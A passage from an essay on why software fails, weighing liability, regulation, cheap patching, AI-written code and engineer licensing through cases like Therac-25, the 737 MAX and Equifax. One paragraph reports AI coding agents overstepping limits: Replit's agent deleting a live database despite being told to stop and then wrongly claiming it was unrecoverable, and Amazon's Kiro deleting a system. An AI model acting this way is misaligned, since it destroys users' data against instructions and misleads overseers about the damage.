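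Regulation was also weak. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let AECL sell the machine because it was similar to older ones, without closely examining the software. A 1990 law, passed partly in response to the accidents, required hospitals to report deaths caused by devices and allowed the FDA to regulate how manufacturers design them. FDA rules issued in 1996 required manufacturers to control the design process and validate software. An international standard, IEC 62304, now sorts medical software into three classes by the injury it could cause, much as aviation does.

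Medical devices still fail often enough to worry regulators. A 2013 study by Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues found that computer-related problems caused about 23 percent of the 5,294 device recalls in the United States between 2006 and 2011. This suggests that manufacturers still find many defects after sale, despite regulation and the high cost of harming a patient. It doesn't show that the rules failed, because many recalls happen before anyone gets hurt and newer devices rely more on computers.

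### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the hardest case for the cost explanation. Boeing had long experience, the aircraft had to be certified, and a crash was certain to be very expensive. Yet two crashes less than five months apart killed 346 people.

Boeing had given the 737 larger engines and mounted them farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. A program called MCAS compensated by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS acted only if the aircraft was both flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air and turning or climbing hard enough to produce a strong force. It could move that part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

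In 2016 Boeing found that the aircraft needed help at lower speeds too, so it dropped the force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it. The MAX had two sensors measuring its angle to the air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. A single faulty sensor could now cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Choi recounts that Boeing's management did not tell the FAA or the airlines' pilots about the change.

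The certification rules required more care from Boeing the more dangerous it judged a failure to be. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction below catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, since the rules do not allow a single fault to be able to cause a catastrophe. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the multiple alarms that pilots would face when a sensor failed. The mistake was in the requirements, where Rushby had said that flight software was most vulnerable.

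By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the 737 MAX crisis at more than $18 billion. In 2021 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. A second sensor would have cost far less, but a crash seemed unlikely, while the savings from making the new aircraft feel like the old one were immediate. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

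The FAA misjudged the danger too. After the first crash, in October 2018, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a patch. The second crash came in March 2019, before the patch was ready. The repaired software compares both sensors and acts only once for each event. A 2020 law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a command from the pilot.

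### Separating cost from regulation

| Case | Who bore most of the cost of failure? | Who checked the software from outside? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical data leak | Often customers, banks and other businesses | Usually nobody before release | Frequent leaks |
| Knight Capital's trading software | The firm itself | Nobody approved the update | $440 million lost in 45 minutes |
| Space Shuttle | NASA and its crews | NASA, as the customer | Very few known errors |
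| Therac-25 | Patients, and AECL through lawsuits | The FDA, lightly | Six massive overdoses |
| Airliners up to 2012 | Passengers and manufacturers | Aviation regulators | No crash attributed to software |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers, their families and Boeing | The FAA, relying partly on Boeing's staff | Two crashes, 346 deaths |

The cost explanation works best for ordinary software. A company that typically loses well under 1 percent of its revenue in a data leak will not pay $83 a line each year to maintain its programs, and its customers may not want it to. If the company bore the harm, many precautions that now look wasteful would be worth taking.

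The dangerous cases show that the prospect of heavy losses is not enough to make a company careful. Knight Capital updated its servers carelessly even though it would bear the losses itself. AECL and Boeing both faced serious consequences, but they misjudged the danger and so acted as if they had much less to lose. Regulation helps by making a manufacturer assess the danger before anyone gets hurt, and it can require a precaution that looks unprofitable to the company. But Boeing's regulator relied on the company's own assessment, so the same mistake weakened both the company's incentive to be careful and the regulator's oversight.

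Governments mostly regulate products that kill people, so the makers who face strict rules are usually also the ones for whom failure is costly, and six cases aren't enough to show how much each factor contributes. The Shuttle suggests that a knowledgeable customer can do a regulator's job. Among companies without such a customer, the cost of failure seems to explain much of how hard they try to prevent it, but far less of whether they find the defect that matters.

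## Is software less reliable because it can be changed quickly and cheaply?

A company's losses from a defect depend partly on how cheaply it can make repairs. An owner who finds a weak joint in a bridge has to close lanes and send out a crew, and the owner of the next bridge with the same joint has to pay for the same work. A software company can write one patch and send copies to a million customers for almost nothing. This may be why companies release programs with so many defects: if repairs are cheap, selling the product sooner and finishing it later is more profitable. But many programmers argue that frequent changes make software more reliable.

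### Why it can pay to sell a program with defects

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003; revised 2006) presents a mathematical model of the argument for selling early. In the model, a company decides when to release a program and how much to spend on patching it afterwards. An early release gives customers longer use of the program but leaves more defects in it. The two decisions reinforce each other, because a company that can spend more on patches can release earlier.

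Whether early release is profitable can depend on the number of customers, because the company can spread the cost of writing a patch over all of them. Suppose releasing a program six months early is worth $10 to each customer. The extra defects would do each customer $15 of harm if nobody repaired them, but only $3 if the company sent out a patch soon after release. With the patch, early release is worth a net $7 to each customer. If the patch costs $700,000 to write and the company can raise its price by the full $7, early release is profitable with more than 100,000 customers.

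A car maker would have to pay a garage to repair every car. If each repair cost $20, selling early would lose $13 a car, no matter how many cars it sold. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* likewise concludes that market size does not affect the quality of physical goods. It also predicts that, at comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more defects than a monopolist selling physical goods does, and then spends more on support.

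The model's monopolist releases software later, and with fewer defects, than would be best for society, so the model doesn't imply that software companies release too early. For instance, if the company in the example could charge for only half of what customers gain, or $3.50 each, it would need 200,000 customers to justify the early release. With 150,000 customers it would wait, even though the early release would be worth $1.05 million to them and the patch would cost only $700,000.

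That result can reverse if outsiders bear some of the harm. Suppose the extra defects also cause data leaks, which cost people who aren't customers an average of $5 for every customer. The early release is then worth only $2 a customer to society, so it is worthwhile only with more than 350,000 customers, but a company with 250,000 would still release early.

Competition can also lead a company to release its software earlier. When Arora and colleagues added a second company to the 2003 model, the company whose product customers valued more released earlier than a monopolist would. Its product had more defects at first, but it spent more on patching. Companies' patching seems to respond to what others do. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), Arora, Forman and colleagues found that the time a company took to patch a shared vulnerability depended on the other companies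 affected, including some in different markets.

According to the model in *Patching the Cloud*, a company that runs its program on its own servers does best to release earlier, with more defects, and to repair a smaller share of them than a company whose customers run the program themselves. This holds even though the company running its own servers bears more of the cost of its defects. So making a company bear more of that cost, which looked promising for data leaks, need not lead it to release software with fewer defects.

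Early release has another attraction, which is that customers help to find the defects. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, note that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million automatic crash reports a day by 2010. Testers often can't reproduce these crashes, because they arise from a customer's particular combination of programs and settings. In August and Niculescu's model, defects come to light at this rate:

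new defects found per month = λ × (defects not yet found)

Before release, λ depends on the company's own testers. After release, it is the number of users, times the share who send reports, times the rate at which each user finds a given defect. If the testers find 10 percent of the remaining defects a month, half the users send reports, and each user has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a given defect in a month, then users find and report defects faster than the testers find them once there are more than 200,000 users.

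Release dates only partly explain defects, though. August and Niculescu also quote figures for software companies ranked by how carefully they control their work. The least controlled companies averaged 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code, compared with about one at the most controlled.

### How long customers take to install a patch

The early release in the example is worthwhile only if customers install the patch. The Equifax breach and WannaCry show what can happen if they don't. Equifax's attackers used a vulnerability that already had a patch. WannaCry, a program that spread from computer to computer and locked people's files, struck more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had patched the defect it used.

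Organisations have recently taken longer to repair vulnerabilities. Verizon's 2026 breach report covers more than 22,000 breaches in the year to October 2025. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 percent of the cases where Verizon knew the entry point, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Verizon also looked at how more than 13,000 organisations handled the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of them, down from 38 percent, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

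*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes records from Qualys, a company that sells tools for managing vulnerabilities and supplied some of Verizon's data. The records count each affected copy of a program separately. Four weeks after CISA added a vulnerability to its list, 35 percent of copies were still unrepaired, compared with 27 percent the year before. About 9 percent, or 47 million copies, had no prospect of being repaired soon.

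Abbasi attributes the delay to volume rather than slack effort, because the median time from detecting a problem to closing it stayed at nine days while the number of cases grew nearly eightfold in four years, to 527 million. The 43-day median is probably longer because a single neglected computer can keep a vulnerability open. Abbasi concludes that organisations should automate the work. Qualys has an interest in that conclusion, but the growing backlog is consistent with Verizon's figures.

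Organisations also have good reasons to delay installing patches. A patch can introduce a new defect, and staff at a hospital or factory may need approval and a quiet hour before they restart an important computer. Online services avoid most of this problem because the company patches its own servers and customers don't have to do anything. The assumption that repair is cheap therefore holds much better for a web service than for a program installed on customers' machines, where customers bear part of the cost.

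### Small changes that a team can undo

Programmers who favour frequent releases also rely on the low cost of changing software. Suppose one change in 100 contains a mistake that causes a failure. If a team releases 100 changes together, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one causes a failure, and when that happens the team has to search all 100 for the cause. If it releases each change separately, it will cause just as many failures on average, but it can repair them sooner because it will usually know at once which change to blame.

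Teams that make frequent releases rely on several safeguards. Automated tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so a team can repeat thousands of checks after every change. These tests catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to test for. In a staged rollout, the team first sends the new version to a small share of users, watches for problems, and then gradually extends it to everyone. If something goes wrong, the team can roll back to the previous version.

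A staged rollout works very well against a defect that affects every user, like the one in the CrowdStrike update. If the company had tried that file on 1 percent of its customers first, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Rarer defects can go undetected. If a defect affects one user in 100,000, a first group of 10,000 people has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and the team would need about 300,000 people for a 95 percent chance. A defect can also stay hidden for months, as one did for about four months before Microsoft's email outage in November 2026.

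Rollback restores the program but not necessarily the data. If the faulty version has overwritten customers' records, the team also needs a backup, and backups can fail, as some of GitLab's did in 2017.

### What the DORA surveys measured

DORA, Google's research programme, has supplied much of the evidence for frequent releases. It measures a team's speed by how long a change takes to reach users, how often the team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the change failure rate and the share of unplanned releases made because of an incident.

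DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) groups respondents to a survey DORA ran in June and July 2025 into seven types of team. Two types, which together made up 40 percent of respondents, were both faster and more stable than average. The report concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a "myth".

The survey shows that many teams are both fast and stable, but not that a slow team would become more stable by speeding up. A team may be fast and stable because its programmers are skilled or its program is simple. Another 15 percent of respondents worked in teams that were stable and relatively slow. The report's example of a fast but unstable team is a type that it elsewhere describes as slow.

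The way the change failure rate is calculated also favours frequent releases. In the example of 100 changes, the rate is 63 percent for a team that releases them together and 1 percent for a team that releases them one at a time. Users experience about the same number of mistakes either way, although the second team can probably fix them faster.

### Firefox before and after

In 2011, Mozilla switched from releasing a major new version of Firefox about once a year to releasing one every six weeks. In a 2012 paper, Foutse Khomh and colleagues compared versions from before and after the switch. Users did not encounter significantly more defects after the change, and Mozilla repaired defects faster, but the newer versions tended to crash sooner after users started them.

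A later study of Firefox's testing, by Mika Mäntylä and colleagues, found that testers working to the shorter schedule covered a narrower range of features and examined the riskiest ones more deeply. Mozilla also found it harder to build a large community of testers. Firefox was changing in other ways at the same time, so neither study can isolate the effect of the schedule. Still, Firefox became neither clearly safer nor clearly worse when Mozilla released it about eight times as often, which doesn't fit a simple version of either argument.

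### When AI writes the changes

AI tools make it even cheaper to write a change. If cheap change lowers reliability, programs written with AI should fail more often. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in speed and a 7.2 percent rise in instability. In 2025, it found that greater use of AI was associated with higher speed, but still with higher instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was unsurprising because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability tends to come second.

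These are associations between survey answers, and DORA's measure of adoption includes how much people trust AI as well as how much they use it. Most respondents thought AI was helping. 59 percent said it had improved the quality of their code, and 10 percent said it had made it worse. The figures are also old for a subject that changes so quickly. In mid-2025, 61 percent of respondents never used AI agents that make changes without direct supervision.

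Newer studies use records of what programmers did. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not. Tools that suggest the next few words or lines raised coding activity by 40 percent, and with agents that work on their own, the cumulative increase reached 180 percent. But according to MIT Sloan, the same developers produced only about 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases.

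Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that people still do. They estimate that AI is a poor substitute for human effort in producing finished software, so extra code is of limited use until people do the rest of the work. A company in this position can hire more people to check changes, or it can check each change less.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The study attributed about a 1.5-fold increase to individual developers' use of AI. The rest came from a rise that affected everyone at once, which AI may or may not have caused.

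The company's total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew only by half. Reviewing changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

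Washington State's bridge checkers initial calculations line by line, so there is a record of their work. A software reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully for an hour or not at all.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, so He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But the number of failures matters more to users than the share. The researchers estimated that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer made 1.4 times as many reversals and 2.6 times as many defect repairs as before. They could not tell whether the repairs fixed old defects or new ones introduced by AI. They also warn that counting reversals misses many defects and incidents. For example, a change that exposed customers' data would count as a success until somebody noticed the problem.

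Outages are hard to trace to AI with confidence, but some cases come close. The Financial Times reported that a 13-hour outage of an Amazon cloud service in China in December 2025 began after engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes, and it deleted and rebuilt the system the service ran on. Amazon blamed human error, saying an engineer had broader permissions than intended. In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to stop making changes, then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. GitLab's engineer had also deleted a live database, without using AI, so poor safeguards may be as much to blame for these failures as the AI tools. But an agent can make more changes in a day than a person can, so it has more chances to run into a weak safeguard.

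### Harm that a patch cannot undo

A patch can end an outage, and a shop that fixes its checkout page within ten minutes loses little. But a patch can't make the Social Security numbers stolen from Equifax secret again, or bring back the patients killed by the Therac-25. If cheap repair were the whole explanation for defects, companies would take much more care over failures they can't repair. Aircraft makers generally do, though regulators also require it. Companies that store personal data often don't, even though a leak is among the most permanent failures that don't injure anyone.

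The externality described earlier helps explain the difference. After a leak, the company can still repair its software cheaply, while the permanent damage falls mostly on other people. Cheap change therefore gives a company a reason to release defects of every kind, and if it doesn't bear the cost of irreversible damage, it has less reason to treat the defects that cause it differently.

Cheap software changes can also introduce danger into products that engineers used to make safe by other means. One of Wayne's interviewees said that teams often ask their programmers to work around electronic or mechanical problems because software is easier to change. Boeing did something similar with MCAS on the 737 MAX. Expecting a fairly quick patch may also have made it easier for the FAA to let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash.

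Computer chips give a clearer test of the explanation, because engineers design them in languages much like programming languages but can't easily change them after manufacture. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes divided numbers wrongly. Its designers had left five entries out of a table built into the chip. Intel estimated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, making it even rarer than the 5,000-year defects in IBM's programs. A software company might never have fixed it. Intel could not send out a patch, and after a public outcry it offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million.

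Intel and other chip makers later checked their arithmetic circuits with mathematical proof, which most software companies still rarely use. Intel also began building chips that it could partly correct with updates, which lowered the cost of some later mistakes. Intel seems to have changed its methods more because of the $475 million loss than because of any outside rule, since its engineers did not need a licence to design a chip.

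## Is software less reliable because its engineers are not licensed?

Most people who write software need no licence, and neither did Intel's chip designers. If the lack of licensing explains why software fails so often, engineers in fields that require licences should produce fewer failures than engineers in similar fields that do not. The records of American, British and Canadian engineers provide some ways to check this.

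### Where engineering licences came from

Wyoming passed the first American licensing law for engineers in 1907. Wayne attributes the law to irrigation projects that kept going over budget, which legislators hoped accredited engineers would prevent by estimating costs better. McGuirt (2007), in *The Professional Engineering Century*, instead attributes it to inaccurate maps. Anyone who wanted state water for irrigation had to file a map of the streams, canals and reservoirs involved. Clarence Johnston, who became the state engineer in 1903, found that lawyers and notaries were drawing many of these maps and getting them wrong. He helped write the bill, and later told a friend that the maps improved astonishingly within months.

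McGuirt's version seems better supported because it draws on Johnston's own letter. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2014) also traces the law to unqualified people who called themselves engineers. By either account, the law had little to do with collapses.

California's law did follow a disaster. The legislature had passed a registration act in 1925, but because of a clerical error the governor never signed it, according to Engineering and Science, a Caltech magazine. In March 1928 the St Francis Dam, north of Los Angeles, collapsed and killed at least 400 people. In 1929 the state created a board to license civil engineers, according to the *2023-24 Sunset Review Report* (2024) from BPELSG, the board's successor.

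A licensing requirement would probably not have stopped the dam's designer, William Mulholland. He was largely self-taught, but he had run the city's water system for decades and would almost certainly have qualified on experience. The project lacked an independent check. The coroner's jury concluded that nobody should build a great dam on the judgement of one person, however eminent. In 1929 California also put city-owned dams under state supervision, so we can't tell from their later record whether licensing or supervision helped.

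Texas created its engineering licensing board in 1937, months after a gas leak blew up a school in New London and killed about 300 people. The state also required gas companies to add a smell to their gas. In 1947, Montana became the last state to pass a licensing law. Safety was not the only motive. David Steinman, a bridge builder who founded the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), said the laws also protected the profession's good name.

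### The exam that few people took

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. Its licensing board asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help define what an exam should test. The ACM's governing council decided in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000, the ACM withdrew from the joint committee that was working on the request.

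White and Simons (2002), in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*, explained why the ACM opposed licensing. Under American law, software engineers could be licensed only as Professional Engineers, which meant passing tests on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The public would also take a licence as a promise that its holder could produce consistently reliable software, and the ACM thought nobody yet knew enough to promise that.

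Other organisations carried on. Laplante, an American software engineering professor, predicted in *Safe and secure software systems* that at least ten states would require licences for some software engineers by 2013. In an IEEE Computer Society survey reported by NSPE, nearly 63 percent of software engineers agreed that they should need a licence if their work affected public health, safety or welfare.

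A national licensing exam for software engineers opened in 2013. By early 2018, only 81 people had taken it in five annual sittings. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), 15 people took it for the first time in April 2017, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering exam and 55 for naval architecture. NCEES, the council of state licensing boards that ran the exam, ended it after the April 2019 sitting.

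The council's exam director, Tim Miller, said it was hard to get people to take an exam if state boards weren't regulating the work. This also explains why so many software engineers supported licensing but so few applied. Supporting a rule in a survey takes little effort, whereas a licence usually requires a degree, four years of experience and two exams, and few software employers asked for one. The exam's failure therefore shows that software engineers saw little value in a voluntary licence, but it is much weaker evidence of what a compulsory one would do.

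### The case for personal responsibility

Supporters of licensing argue that software now does the jobs that made licences necessary elsewhere. Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, pointed out that software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in aircraft, factories and medical devices, and that engineers relied on it to design other critical products. Yet little may be known about the people who write it. For example, one person wrote the program for the Therac-25, a radiation machine, and when lawyers later questioned the manufacturer's employees, none could describe the programmer's education or experience.

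The Danish programmer Poul-Henning Kamp made the argument more bluntly in 2021 in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers. That May, criminals had locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In July, criminals attacked more than 200 companies through a defect in a little-known supplier's program. Denmark regulates 129 jobs by law, including installing toilets and running pet shops, but none in computing, so someone barred from every other trade for incompetence or fraud could still take charge of a pipeline's computer security.

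Kamp says the regulated trades mostly require proof of education and liability insurance. Employers check programmers' qualifications but trust them so little that many set their own tests, and nobody asks about insurance. Kamp wants programmers to bear professional liability and software companies to bear product liability. The EU's new directive partly meets the second demand but puts no duty on individual programmers.

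In his September 2026 essay *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, Pete Warden, a software engineer who has worked at Apple, also wants more accountability but thinks that controlling who may write software "just won't work". He estimates that the United States has about two million software engineers, many of them self-taught, and only about 200,000 civil engineers. Software can also come from anywhere in the world. The objection is weaker than it looks, because generally only the engineer who approves a design needs a licence.

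Warden's more serious objection is that an executive can overrule or replace an engineer who refuses to release dangerous software. An executive can replace a bridge engineer too, but still needs a licensed engineer willing to seal the plans. Warden instead proposes that the industry set up a voluntary accreditation scheme and give each project one owner who can veto decisions that affect safety. If the company overruled the owner, the owner's written objection could help people who later sued.

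The accreditation scheme would need to attract far more people than the 2013 exam did. Warden hopes that governments and other large buyers will demand better software, which might give programmers a reason to join. No law would back the veto, so it would depend on companies choosing to respect it.

### Malpractice without a licence

Choi proposes holding programmers accountable without licensing them. American courts have almost always refused to treat programmers as professionals. In a 1992 case about a hospital's computer system, a judge listed the marks of a profession, including long formal training, a licence and a code of ethics with penalties for breaking it. Choi traces such lists to early 20th-century sociologists, who had largely described medicine and law as they already were.

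Choi proposes a different test. An occupation should count as a profession if bad outcomes are a regular part of the work, if they happen mainly because the science is inexact, and if society needs people to do the work even when it is likely to go badly. Doctors, for example, treat patients who will probably die, and experts can reasonably disagree about the treatment. Choi's *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* (2021), a shorter version for programmers, gives two examples of occupations that fail the test: electricians, because they largely agree on how to wire a house safely, and tiger keepers, because society could do without them.

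Choi thinks courts should judge programmers as they judge doctors, by the customs of their own profession, because any sizeable program has defects despite careful work, no known method reliably removes them all, and almost everything now depends on software. Under that rule, a programmer who had followed custom would nearly always win in court, even if the jury thought the custom careless.

Iowa's Democratic Party used an app to report the results of its 2020 presidential caucuses, and the app crashed and misreported votes. A small team had built it in under two months, without independent testing. If someone had suffered a loss because of the app and sued, an ordinary jury could decide that releasing it without such testing was careless. Under Choi's rule, experts would have to testify about whether competent small teams normally arrange independent tests. If most do not, the team would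 probably win.

Choi's standard could therefore be lenient. Kamp, criticizing industry best practice, wrote that the 200 companies attacked in July 2021 could probably all claim to have followed it. Customs can also get worse. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as programmers submitted more of them. If other companies did the same, the legal standard could come to require less review.

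Choi answers that programmers now face almost no liability, so even a lenient standard would increase their liability. Lawsuits would also force them to agree on what competent work looks like and write it down. This seems plausible for a field whose customs are vague, though it could take years of cases.

The claim that the science is inexact also fits some failures much better than others. Experts may disagree about how to design a complicated new system, but few would defend leaving a known vulnerability unpatched for months, as Equifax did, or sending an untested file to every customer at once, as CrowdStrike did. Those are mistakes in routine work, closer to an electrician's. Choi accepts that routine tasks may fall outside professional work even in medicine and law, so a court could apply ordinary negligence to mistakes like these.

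Choi's proposal also gives programmers a reason to stop comparing themselves with civil engineers. In Choi's view, courts defer less to civil engineers than they once did because civil engineers have become better at their work. To win professional status, the software industry would have to persuade courts that it cannot make programs reliably safe.

### Objections from safety researchers

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had tested whether separately written programs fail together, chaired an ACM task force on licensing. It unanimously opposed licensing the engineers who write safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, gave several practical reasons:

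- The first licensing exam covered subjects like chemistry and thermodynamics, which left students little time for computer science.
- The second exam was multiple-choice, which could not reasonably test the judgement that safety-critical work requires.
- Updating an exam took about three years, during which much of computing might change.
- Software companies work across state lines, so an engineer might need dozens of licences.

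Some of these problems have shrunk. The 2013 exam covered software engineering, and since 2014 candidates have been able to take a version of the first exam for electrical and computer engineers. American universities now offer accredited software engineering degrees, which the task force could not find in 2002. The IEEE Computer Society has also published several editions of a guide to what software engineers should know, although knowing that material doesn't prove that someone can build a safe radiation machine.

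Other objections to licensing still stand. Most states license people simply as engineers and leave them to judge their own competence in a particular field. Knight and Leveson also expected exams to set a low standard, because an exam that excluded many programmers would be unacceptable during a shortage. Their strongest objection was that virtually everyone who writes safety-critical software works for a company or government and would be exempt from licensing.

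They also feared the malpractice suits that Choi wants. Juries and insurers might come to define good engineering, and a programmer might have to choose between the safest method and the one easiest to defend in court. Insurance premiums in some professions had reached $50,000 a year. Choi's reliance on custom partly answers the worry about juries, since jurors could not substitute their own views. But insurers could still favour familiar methods, and some Australian engineers already rely more on routine because they fear liability.

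### Engineers who work without a licence

The exemption that Knight and Leveson described covers much of American engineering. Golden (2017), in *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions*, mentions a common explanation, that early supporters of licensing accepted the exemption to overcome industry's resistance. According to NSPE, 53 states and territories allow exemptions in some form. Most cover people who design products for their employer, and federal employees generally don't need state licences either.

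As a result, most American engineers have no licence. Hur and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which 31 percent of civil engineers and 9 percent of electrical engineers held one. The share for civil engineers was 44 percent in 1995, but that figure comes from a different source, so the fall may not be real.

The exemption lets us compare the effect of licensing people with that of checking what they make.

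| Product | Must an engineer hold a licence? | Who checks the design from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| American highway bridge | Yes, to seal the plans | Usually the state that owns it, under national rules |
| American airliner | No | The FAA, partly through staff it approves at the manufacturer |
| American car | No | Nobody before sale, but federal safety standards and recalls apply |
| Ordinary English building | No | A building inspector |
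| Ordinary software | No | Usually nobody |

Airliners are the strongest evidence that engineers can make very safe products without personal licences. For decades, unlicensed engineers designed them and regulators certified them, and their safety record was excellent until the 737 MAX. Cars are weaker evidence. In a federal study of 5,470 American crashes between 2005 and 2007, investigators thought the vehicle was the immediate reason for only about 2 percent, but they mostly inspected the outside of the cars and could easily have missed a software defect.

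Licensed engineers also make fatal mistakes. An engineer sealed the drawings for the Hyatt walkways, and licensed engineers designed the Miami footbridge. In an article on the website of Florida's licensing board, Bracken warns that a licence "is no guarantee" of competent work.

The best evidence for licensing is a gas disaster in Massachusetts. On 13 September 2018, workers in Lawrence took an old iron gas main out of service without moving the lines that measured its pressure. As the pressure in the abandoned pipe fell, the pressure-control equipment opened fully and forced high-pressure gas into homes. Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, killed one person and sent at least 21 to hospital.

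The engineer who drew up the plans had no licence and, under the state's exemption for utilities, did not need one. He had not looked at the drawings that showed the pressure lines and knew little about what the lines did. The NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018) concluded that a full review by every department, together with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. Massachusetts ended the exemption for gas work that December. According to CBS News, an NTSB official later said that 31 states exempted designers of gas systems from licensing.

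The NTSB's conclusion combines two remedies, review of the plans and a licensed engineer's seal, and the review alone might have been enough. The department that kept the maps of the pressure lines never saw the plans, because the engineer didn't think the work concerned that department. A licensed engineer with the same incomplete drawings might have missed the lines too, but one who had to take personal responsibility for the plans would have had more reason to ask for the rest.

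### Britain and Canada

Britain has no general licence for structural engineers. "Chartered engineer" is a protected title, and clients and insurers often insist on it, but in England someone without it can legally design an ordinary building. Building inspectors check the work instead. There is no clear sign that British buildings collapse more often than American ones, though collapses are too rare, and the records too patchy, to rule out a modest difference.

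Dams are an exception. In 1925 two dams above the Welsh village of Dolgarrog failed and killed 16 people. Parliament responded in 1930 with a law that only engineers from officially approved panels could design large reservoirs. Nobody in Britain has died in a dam failure since. But the same law required an independent engineer to inspect each reservoir at least every ten years, so in Britain, as in California, the effect of licensing can't be separated from the effect of inspection.

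England tightened its building rules in response to the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people, but it did not start licensing structural engineers. Since 2023, the people who design and carry out building work have had a legal duty to be competent, and builders of tall residential blocks have needed a regulator's approval before starting. Building inspectors must now register individually. In 2024 the public inquiry into the fire recommended that the government regulate fire engineers by law and license the main contractors on high-risk buildings. The government said in February 2025 that it would act on the recommendations.

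Canada regulates software engineering more strictly than either country. Its provinces regulate engineering through self-governing bodies, and most restrict the title "software engineer" to people with a licence. Alberta's regulator went to court to stop the software company Jobber from using the title, but a judge ruled for the company in November 2023. The provincial legislature exempted software engineers from the restriction the following month.

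It is hard to tell whether these rules make Canadian software more reliable, because Canadians use mostly the same programs as everyone else. Someone without a licence can also do much the same work under the title "software developer". The rules didn't prevent the failure of the federal government's Phoenix pay system, which paid more than half of about 290,000 employees the wrong amount after it launched in 2016. Canada's auditor general found that Phoenix's managers had cut back testing, removed important functions and cancelled a trial run to stay within their budget and schedule. That fits Warden's concern that engineers lack the power to stop an unsafe release.

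### Does licensing improve the work?

Economists have studied licensing mainly in medicine, teaching and the trades. In a 2015 White House review of 12 studies, stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2.

Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle published one of the best-known studies of occupational licensing in 2000, using dental records from 464 new US Air Force recruits, whose teeth reflected the care they had received in their home states. Recruits from states with tougher licensing rules for dentists did not have healthier teeth, but dentists in the strictest states earned about 12 percent more per hour. Studies of New York City teachers found that certification made little difference to pupils' test results, while teachers with the same certification differed greatly in their effect on those results.

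Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied home repairs using data from an online platform that matches customers with tradespeople. Stricter licensing rules were associated with fewer offers and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. However, customers can't easily judge whether hidden wiring is safe, so their satisfaction may not reflect the harm that licences are meant to prevent.

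Stricter licensing could even make people less safe by reducing the number of qualified workers. In 1981 Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston reported that states with fewer electricians per person had more accidental electrocutions, perhaps because more people did their own wiring. They compared states at one point in time, so other differences between the states may explain the deaths.

One of the clearest benefits of licensing comes from midwifery. American states and cities began requiring midwives to be licensed at different times between 1900 and 1940. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues compared places that had just introduced the requirement with places that had not, and estimated that it cut maternal deaths by about 7 percent. Because they could follow each place before and after the change, their evidence is stronger than a comparison between strict and lenient states.

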